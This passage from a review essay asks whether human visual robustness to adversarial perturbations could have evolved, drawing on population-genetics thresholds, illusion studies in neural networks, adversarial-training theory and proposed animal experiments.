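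Illusions of brightness and colour appear more consistently. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which Gómez-Villa and colleagues found human-like brightness shifts in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Ranka and Chopra examined how six such models and three models trained for recognition respond internally to two regions of the same colour that look different to people. In their main denoising model, the responses differed 2.2 to 4.5 times as much with the surrounding context as without it. All six denoising models showed at least a medium-sized effect, and the recognition models showed a weaker one. But when Ranka and Chopra transplanted the illusion signal into the processing of a control image, the output did not change, so a model can encode an illusion internally without it affecting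 the picture produced.

Models that answer questions in words raise another problem, because they may recognise a famous figure and repeat what people say about it. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two such models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 new pictures drawn for the study, covering 25 illusions. Some pictures reversed the elements that cause the illusion, and others left them out. If a model sees the illusion, its illusory answer should switch when the elements are reversed and disappear when they are missing.

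With extended reasoning, Sonnet passed such tests for 16 of the 25 illusions, even after Watanabe had given it the true answer. When it picked one side as longer or lighter, for example, it chose the illusory side 85% of the time. When asked for the physical facts instead, it almost never gave the illusory answer. However, both models also described control versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, two figures that seem to move, as moving or shimmering in at least 94% of answers, evidently because the shapes were familiar. Watanabe acknowledges that even the 16 successes may reflect learned descriptions of how such figures look to people.

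This problem doesn't apply to the small restoration networks, which had no captions to learn from. They also have no human ancestors or anatomy, so neither is necessary for the illusions they share with us. Learning to recover a clean image from a degraded one can be enough to produce them. This supports the view that some human illusions are by-products of useful processing. However, people could have the same illusions for other reasons, and an inherited circuit might do what the networks learned to do.

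Comparing networks could test whether illusions and adversarial errors have a common cause. If they do, networks with stronger illusions should be easier to attack. Gomez-Villa's group proposed testing the opposite possibility, that networks which reproduce illusions are more resistant to attacks that do not fool people.

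## Whether natural selection could produce robustness

Small networks trained only to restore images show some of the illusions that people see, so natural selection need not have favoured a feature of human vision directly. Robustness to adversarial perturbations may likewise be a by-product of selection for other traits. Population genetics helps to narrow the possibilities, because a trait must bring a minimum advantage before natural selection can spread it.

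### The smallest advantage that counts

A mutation that slightly improves vision can still die out because its first few carriers happen to leave few offspring. Geneticists call such random changes in frequency genetic drift. They measure its strength by the effective population size N, the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. According to Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, selection in species with two copies of each gene is ineffective when a mutation changes fitness by less than about

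1/(2N)

*GTDrift* puts the limit at 1/N, a difference too small to matter here.

For a trait that prevents some kind of visual error, the advantage is

s = f × c − k

Here f is the number of errors the trait prevents in a lifetime, c is the share of lifetime reproduction that each error would have removed, and k is the share that the trait itself removes. Selection can spread the trait only if s is above the threshold.

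N is usually far smaller than the number of living individuals. For humans before the migration out of Africa, *Mutation Rate Variation is a Primary Determinant of the Distribution of Allele Frequencies in Humans* cites estimates between 7,300 and 12,500. *Evolutionary dynamics of pseudoautosomal region 1 in humans and great apes* estimates 13,000 to 17,000 for bonobos, western lowland gorillas and Sumatran orangutans. The calculations below use 100,000, which makes selection about ten times as sensitive as it probably was in our ancestors. The threshold is then 5 × 10⁻⁶, or five extra offspring per million.

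The threshold is gradual. Under a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a new mutation with an advantage of 1/(2N) is 2.3 times as likely to spread through the whole population as one with no effect. With a tenth of that advantage, it is only 1.1 times as likely.

How often a defence is useful matters as much as the burden it places on the animal, and a soil amoeba provides some evidence for this. Its cells live singly for many generations and gather into a multicellular body only when they starve. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (De Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues, 2019) compared the genomes of 67 strains. The 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their activity in the social stage varied more among strains than the comparison genes did. The study found that this pattern fitted weakened selection better than conflict between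 cells, because selection on these genes is diluted by the generations in which they are inactive. By the same logic, a visual defence that is useful in only one generation in 100 must bring 100 times the benefit when it is needed to be favoured as strongly as one that is useful in every generation.

### Perturbations that arise by chance

*Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that the eyes jump about three times a second and rest for 200 to 300 milliseconds in between. Sixteen waking hours a day for 65 years would give about 4 × 10⁹ of these rests, or fixations. If each fixation brings fresh random noise of length 30, and the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at distance 1, the chance of crossing it is at most 5 × 10⁻³⁷. The expected number of harmful inputs in a lifetime is therefore at most

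4 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁻³⁷ = 2 × 10⁻²⁷

Even if every such error were fatal and the defence had no drawbacks, its advantage would be 2 × 10⁻²⁷, which is below the threshold by a factor of 2.5 × 10²¹. Among 100 billion people, we would expect 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of these errors, so almost certainly nobody has ever made one. On these assumptions, selection cannot have acted on chance perturbations.

Some of the assumptions behind this apparently overwhelming margin matter far more than others. For each assumption, the table gives the value at which selection could begin to act if the others stay fixed.

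| Assumption | Value used | Needed if every error is fatal | Needed if an error costs a millionth of lifetime reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Length of the noise | 30 | 49 | 65 |
| Directions the noise covers, including the one to the boundary | 150,528 | 56,000 | 32,000 |
| Effective population size | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³² |
| Fixations in a lifetime | 4 × 10⁹ | 10³¹ | 10³⁷ |

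No realistic population size or lifespan would change the conclusion, but halving the distance to the boundary would, because the chance of crossing it falls exponentially with the square of that distance. The last column is probably more realistic than the one before it, because a person who misjudges something in one fixation can look again a third of a second later.

Noise of length 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 grey levels, far more than occurs in daylight. At length 10, the chance of an error falls to about 10⁻³²⁷. If this estimate is too low, the most likely reason is its assumption that noise is spread evenly over all directions. Rain, haze and shadows cover fewer directions, so they could cause many more errors. But selection would have acted on these as common natural disturbances.

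### Reliable vision in noise

The distance to the boundary also depends on the visual system, so it can evolve. Suppose an ancestor's vision was as fragile as a standard ResNet50, which the Boundary Attack fooled with perturbations of median length 0.12. With noise of length 30 at every fixation, that ancestor would make an error in 6% of fixations, or about 240 million errors in a lifetime. Selection would strongly favour any mutation that moved the boundary further away, even without an opponent.

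As the boundary moves further away, errors become rarer and selection weakens. Selection effectively stops when removing all the remaining errors would give an advantage of less than 1/(2N), where N is the population size. If the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value, the boundary is then about 7.9σ away if errors are fatal, and 6.0σ if each reduces lifetime reproduction by a millionth. For noise of length 30, σ is 0.077 and these distances are 0.61 and 0.46, four or five times the standard network's 0.12. Population size makes little difference. For the less harmful errors, raising N from 10,000 to a million moves the limit only from 5.6σ to 6.3σ.

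This calculation assumes a flat boundary and strong noise all day, so the figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that natural noise could select for robustness to changes close to the smallest that people can notice, but not to optimised changes of length 30. Any robustness gained this way would be a by-product of selection for tolerance to noise.

*Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for another kind of noise, random variation in how organisms develop and pass on traits. In their model, fitness falls with the square of the distance from the optimum, so variation with standard deviation σ lowers fitness by σ² on average. Halving σ from 0.01 raises average fitness by 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, and halving it again adds 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. A third halving adds 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, just below the threshold for N = 100,000. In a population already at its optimum, selection therefore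 reduces noise only until further gains are too small to overcome drift. If the precision of visual neurons evolves similarly, some of their noise will remain for the same reason.

Changes of view also remove fragility that comes from relying on fine detail. A classifier that relies on a pattern of one-pixel stripes gets the opposite signal when the image shifts by one pixel. An animal that relied on such detail would constantly make mistakes as it moved its eyes and body, so selection or learning should favour coarser features. Perturbations that depend on fine detail would then have little effect, but an attacker could still use coarse patterns that survive a change of view.

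Models give mixed support to the idea that reliability under natural conditions brings wider robustness. Yue and colleagues found that training with random black and white dots helped networks that had their retinal filter, but not networks that used JPEG compression or coarser pixel values instead. This suggests the benefit of noise depends on how the eye first processes an image. However, the attacks in these tests were designed without taking the filter into account, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

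The fly model is evidence against a large gain in robustness as a by-product. Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared it with two similar networks that lacked the fly's detailed wiring. All three did well under natural disturbances, which their responses partly average out over time, but the network with the fly's wiring was the least robust under every kind of adversarial attack tested. The comparison is limited because it used only one trained copy of each network and the two controls had far more adjustable parameters. Still, if the fly had inherited wiring that protects it from optimised patterns, we would expect some sign of this in the model. The researchers conclude that the wiring mainly contributes efficiency.

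### Opponents that supply the inputs

An opponent can easily make errors frequent and harmful enough for selection to act. Suppose brood parasites destroy 5% of a host species' broods, and a mutation prevents a fifth of these losses. Birds with the mutation then raise about 1% more young, an advantage about 2,000 times the threshold for selection to act. So it isn't surprising that some hosts reject foreign eggs.

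Predators lose much less from each mistake. If a bird eats 100,000 insects in its life, overlooking one moth loses it at most one part in 100,000 of its food, and less if it soon finds another insect. A mutation that helped the bird catch one more moth per lifetime would barely pass the threshold. One that gave it 1% more food could bring an advantage as large as the host's, but it would have to prevent about 1,000 mistakes.

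A defence also has to spread before the opponent changes. A mutation with advantage s takes roughly

2 ln(2N)/s

generations to spread through a population. With an advantage of 1% and N = 100,000, that is about 2,400 generations. The digital moths became harder for blue jays to find within 100 generations, and cuckoo finch eggs changed measurably within 50 years. A defence tuned to one deceptive pattern may therefore be out of date long before it is common. A mutation that helps a bird to distinguish many kinds of egg or prey stays useful for longer.

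Opponents therefore plausibly select for better discrimination in general, but they would select only weakly for resistance to changes too small to notice, because their own changes need not be small. A visual system could evolve a defence against optimised changes of length 1 only as a by-product of resisting the larger, visible patterns that opponents produce.

### Learning during life

Learning can respond to a new pattern within a single lifetime, and it also changes what selection acts on. If a million kinds of visual error each reduced an animal's lifetime reproduction by a fraction of 10⁻⁹, an inherited defence against any one of them would give an advantage far below the threshold. But a better learning rule that prevented them all would give an advantage of 10⁻³, which is 200 times the threshold.

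Selection could therefore favour a learning rule that makes vision generally reliable, even though no single error it prevents is important. Networks trained on an infant's blurred, low-contrast view of the world showed a modest gain of this kind. Because the benefit is added up over many errors, it would be hard to show that adversarial inputs caused the learning rule to spread. Unless such inputs caused a fair share of the million errors, the animal's robustness to them would still be a by-product.

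### Adversarial training as a model of coevolution

Adversarial training looks like an accelerated arms race. An attacker searches for a harmful change, the network adjusts, and the attacker searches again. Formally, the training seeks the connection weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

max J(θ, x + δ, y)

where J is again the error score for the correct label y, and the maximum is over every change δ within the pixel budget. Since such training does make networks more robust, perhaps generations of deceptive prey and parasites trained animal vision in the same way.

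The amount of search is very different, though. Three of the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues describe went through the whole ImageNet collection 300 times in training, with three gradient steps for each attack. With about 1.28 million training pictures, that is roughly 1.2 billion gradient steps for each network. An opponent without gradients would need about 300,000 trials for each step to measure the same slopes one pixel value at a time, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ trials in all. The hypothetical moth population described earlier produced a billion moths in 10,000 years.

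The network also receives the right label after every attack. A bird that overlooks a well-camouflaged moth never finds out, so it can't learn from the mistake. The missed meal does affect selection, but only by slightly reducing the bird's number of offspring, and that effect is mixed with every other cause of success and failure.

The two also differ in the attacker's limits and aims. The trainer keeps each change within a fixed budget and attacks to improve the network. A parasite has no such fixed budget and benefits when its host fails, even if the host population then collapses. Training therefore produces robustness to changes within the chosen budget, whereas natural opponents select for resistance to whatever changes they have the resources to make.

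If coevolution had produced human vision by a similar process, we might expect robust networks and people to classify difficult images alike. The evidence is mixed. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Tal Golan's group on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, in which people mostly agreed with robustly trained networks when these disagreed with standard ones. In the newer experiment, which used images designed to make robust networks disagree with one another, each network agreed with people only about half the time. Training against attacks seems to bring networks somewhat closer to human vision, but very different kinds of training could do the same.

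### What robustness costs

The disadvantages of a defence, represented by k in the formula, could prevent it from spreading even where opponents are common. Research on neural networks suggests that defences lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs and require more data and greater capacity.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed the loss of accuracy with a simple model. One strong feature points to the right answer with probability p. Each of many weak features leans slightly towards the right answer, by η, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Take p = 95%, and 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. Averaging the weak features gives the right answer 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 makes them all lean the wrong way, and the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature hardly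 changes under such small shifts and stays 95% accurate. They proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

If all errors are equally harmful, an animal in this model should rely on the strong feature only when opponents attack more than about 4.9% of its inputs. Below that share, using the weak features gives fewer errors overall, so selection would favour that strategy even though it is fragile. This may be the best theoretical reason to expect that evolution left some weaknesses in place.

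The trade-off is not universal, however. If the strong feature is right 99.9% of the time, the formula no longer limits the robustness of a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy. An animal can often strengthen its evidence by looking again or moving closer. Human vision may also avoid the trade-off, as Borji argues, though that depends on how robust people are.

One model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) has two classes, each forming a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. A single labelled example can be enough to classify new points well, but classifying them well under attack takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

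Animals have at least two ways to meet this need. In a second model from the same paper, every true value was either high or low. Adding a fixed step that rounded each value to the nearer level made one example enough again. Because the rounding suited the data, it gave real protection rather than merely hiding the gradient. An inherited structure that suits natural scenes might similarly replace a great deal of experience. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the first model, unlabelled examples can supply the extra data that robustness requires, and animals receive billions of such examples.

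Experience alone may not be enough to make a visual system robust. Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. The images that strongly matched a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" spread over more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of image space, and so did those that matched a string of meaningless letters. CLIP had seen far more pictures than earlier networks but had the same kind of weakness. If experience makes people robust, how they learn from it presumably matters as well as how much they have.

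For capacity, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a general limit. Suppose a network with P parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Its output must then be able to change, per unit of change in the input, by at least about

√(nd/P)

For 1.28 million pictures with 150,528 values each and a network with 200 million parameters, the formula gives about 31. Lowering this to 1 would take about 190 billion parameters. The formula leaves out a constant, so these numbers give only the scale.

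The four robust networks tested by Reznik and colleagues fit the idea that size helps:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Correct, untouched pictures | Correct under attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The larger networks were also more accurate on ordinary pictures, so greater capacity can partly offset the loss of accuracy. But the four networks also differ in design and training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. More computation may bring diminishing returns, since Bartoldson and colleagues predicted in 2024 that robust accuracy on tiny photographs would level off at about 90%.

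Human brains, with roughly 10¹⁴ connections in the cortex, probably have enough capacity for robustness, but a fly's might not. In the comparison by Garcia-Duran and colleagues, one control network had about five times as many connections as the fly model and was more robust to most disturbances. Pruning it to the fly model's 1.51 million connections preserved much of this advantage and improved its resistance to one kind of attack, so the number of connections was not the main obstacle. But the pruned network had 1.5 million separately adjusted parameters, compared with 734 in the fly model, and a real fly would have to inherit or learn such fine adjustments.

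### Telling evolved from learned robustness

Three explanations remain for whatever robustness animals have: an evolved defence, an inherited by-product and learning. They predict different results in animals with controlled histories:

| Test | Evolved defence | Inherited by-product | Learned robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly hatched or newborn animals with no visual experience | Robust | Robust | Fragile |
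| Animals raised with little variation in light and view | Little change | Little change | Less robust |
| Related lineages with and without deceptive opponents, raised alike | More robust with opponents | Similar | Similar |
| Several species with similar experience | Differences follow opponents | Differences follow eyes and habitat | Few differences |

The predictions are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. An inherited trait may appear only as the animal matures, so a lack of robustness in newborns would not prove that robustness is learned. Selection by opponents might also have improved how animals learn, in which case lineages would differ in robustness only after experience.

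Newly hatched chicks are good subjects because they can walk and see within hours, and an experimenter can control everything they see. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience* (2013), Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where the only object was computer-drawn and shown from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could recognise it from new angles, so some reliability under changes of view needs very little visual experience. But the chicks did have some experience, and a new angle is an ordinary variation that nobody had optimised to mislead them.

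The same chambers could test adversarial robustness. An experimenter would raise some chicks with one steady view of an object and others with varied views and lighting, then show both groups small optimised changes to the object. The guide model used to optimise the changes would have to suit a chick's vision. If the chicks raised with varied views resisted the changes better, learning would account for part of their robustness.

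The perturbation experiments described earlier tested adult humans and macaques, all with years of visual experience, so the results cannot separate inherited from learned robustness. They also cover only two primate species, whose visual systems are very similar.

Evidence for a related weakness, the reverse-phi illusion, covers a wider range of species. In this illusion, a moving pattern swaps light and dark from one frame to the next, and observers see it move backwards. Garcia-Duran and colleagues cite evidence of this in people, macaques and flies, and flies also turn their bodies the wrong way. Motion detectors judge direction from a simple statistic, the match between the brightness at one point and the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later, and the illusion reverses this match.

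The adversarial textures that fooled the fly model reversed the same statistic. When the researchers optimised a texture to reverse it, without using the model, the model's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. Textures optimised in the opposite direction left it above 0.8. Lineages as distant as flies and primates share the weakness, so any efficient way to detect motion may have it, and removing it might do more harm than good. Opponents may also have exploited it too rarely for selection to favour a defence.

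Researchers could test these textures on live flies by measuring how often the flies fail to jump away from an approaching object. They could raise some flies in darkness and others in light, and compare related species that face different predators. This test is also less likely than most to be undermined by a poor guide model, because the model has the fly's own wiring.

Comparing lineages with and without deceptive opponents requires care because a lineage may keep its defence long after it stops meeting the opponent, as the Eurasian blackbird's egg rejection might illustrate. By the dilution argument, an unused defence should decay as harmful mutations accumulate, but slowly unless keeping it reduces the animal's fitness. Researchers would therefore need several independent pairs of lineages and a rough idea of when each lineage gained or lost its opponent. They would also need to test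 the animals with both the opponent's patterns and small optimised changes, since a host that rejects foreign eggs may have no special resistance to anything else.
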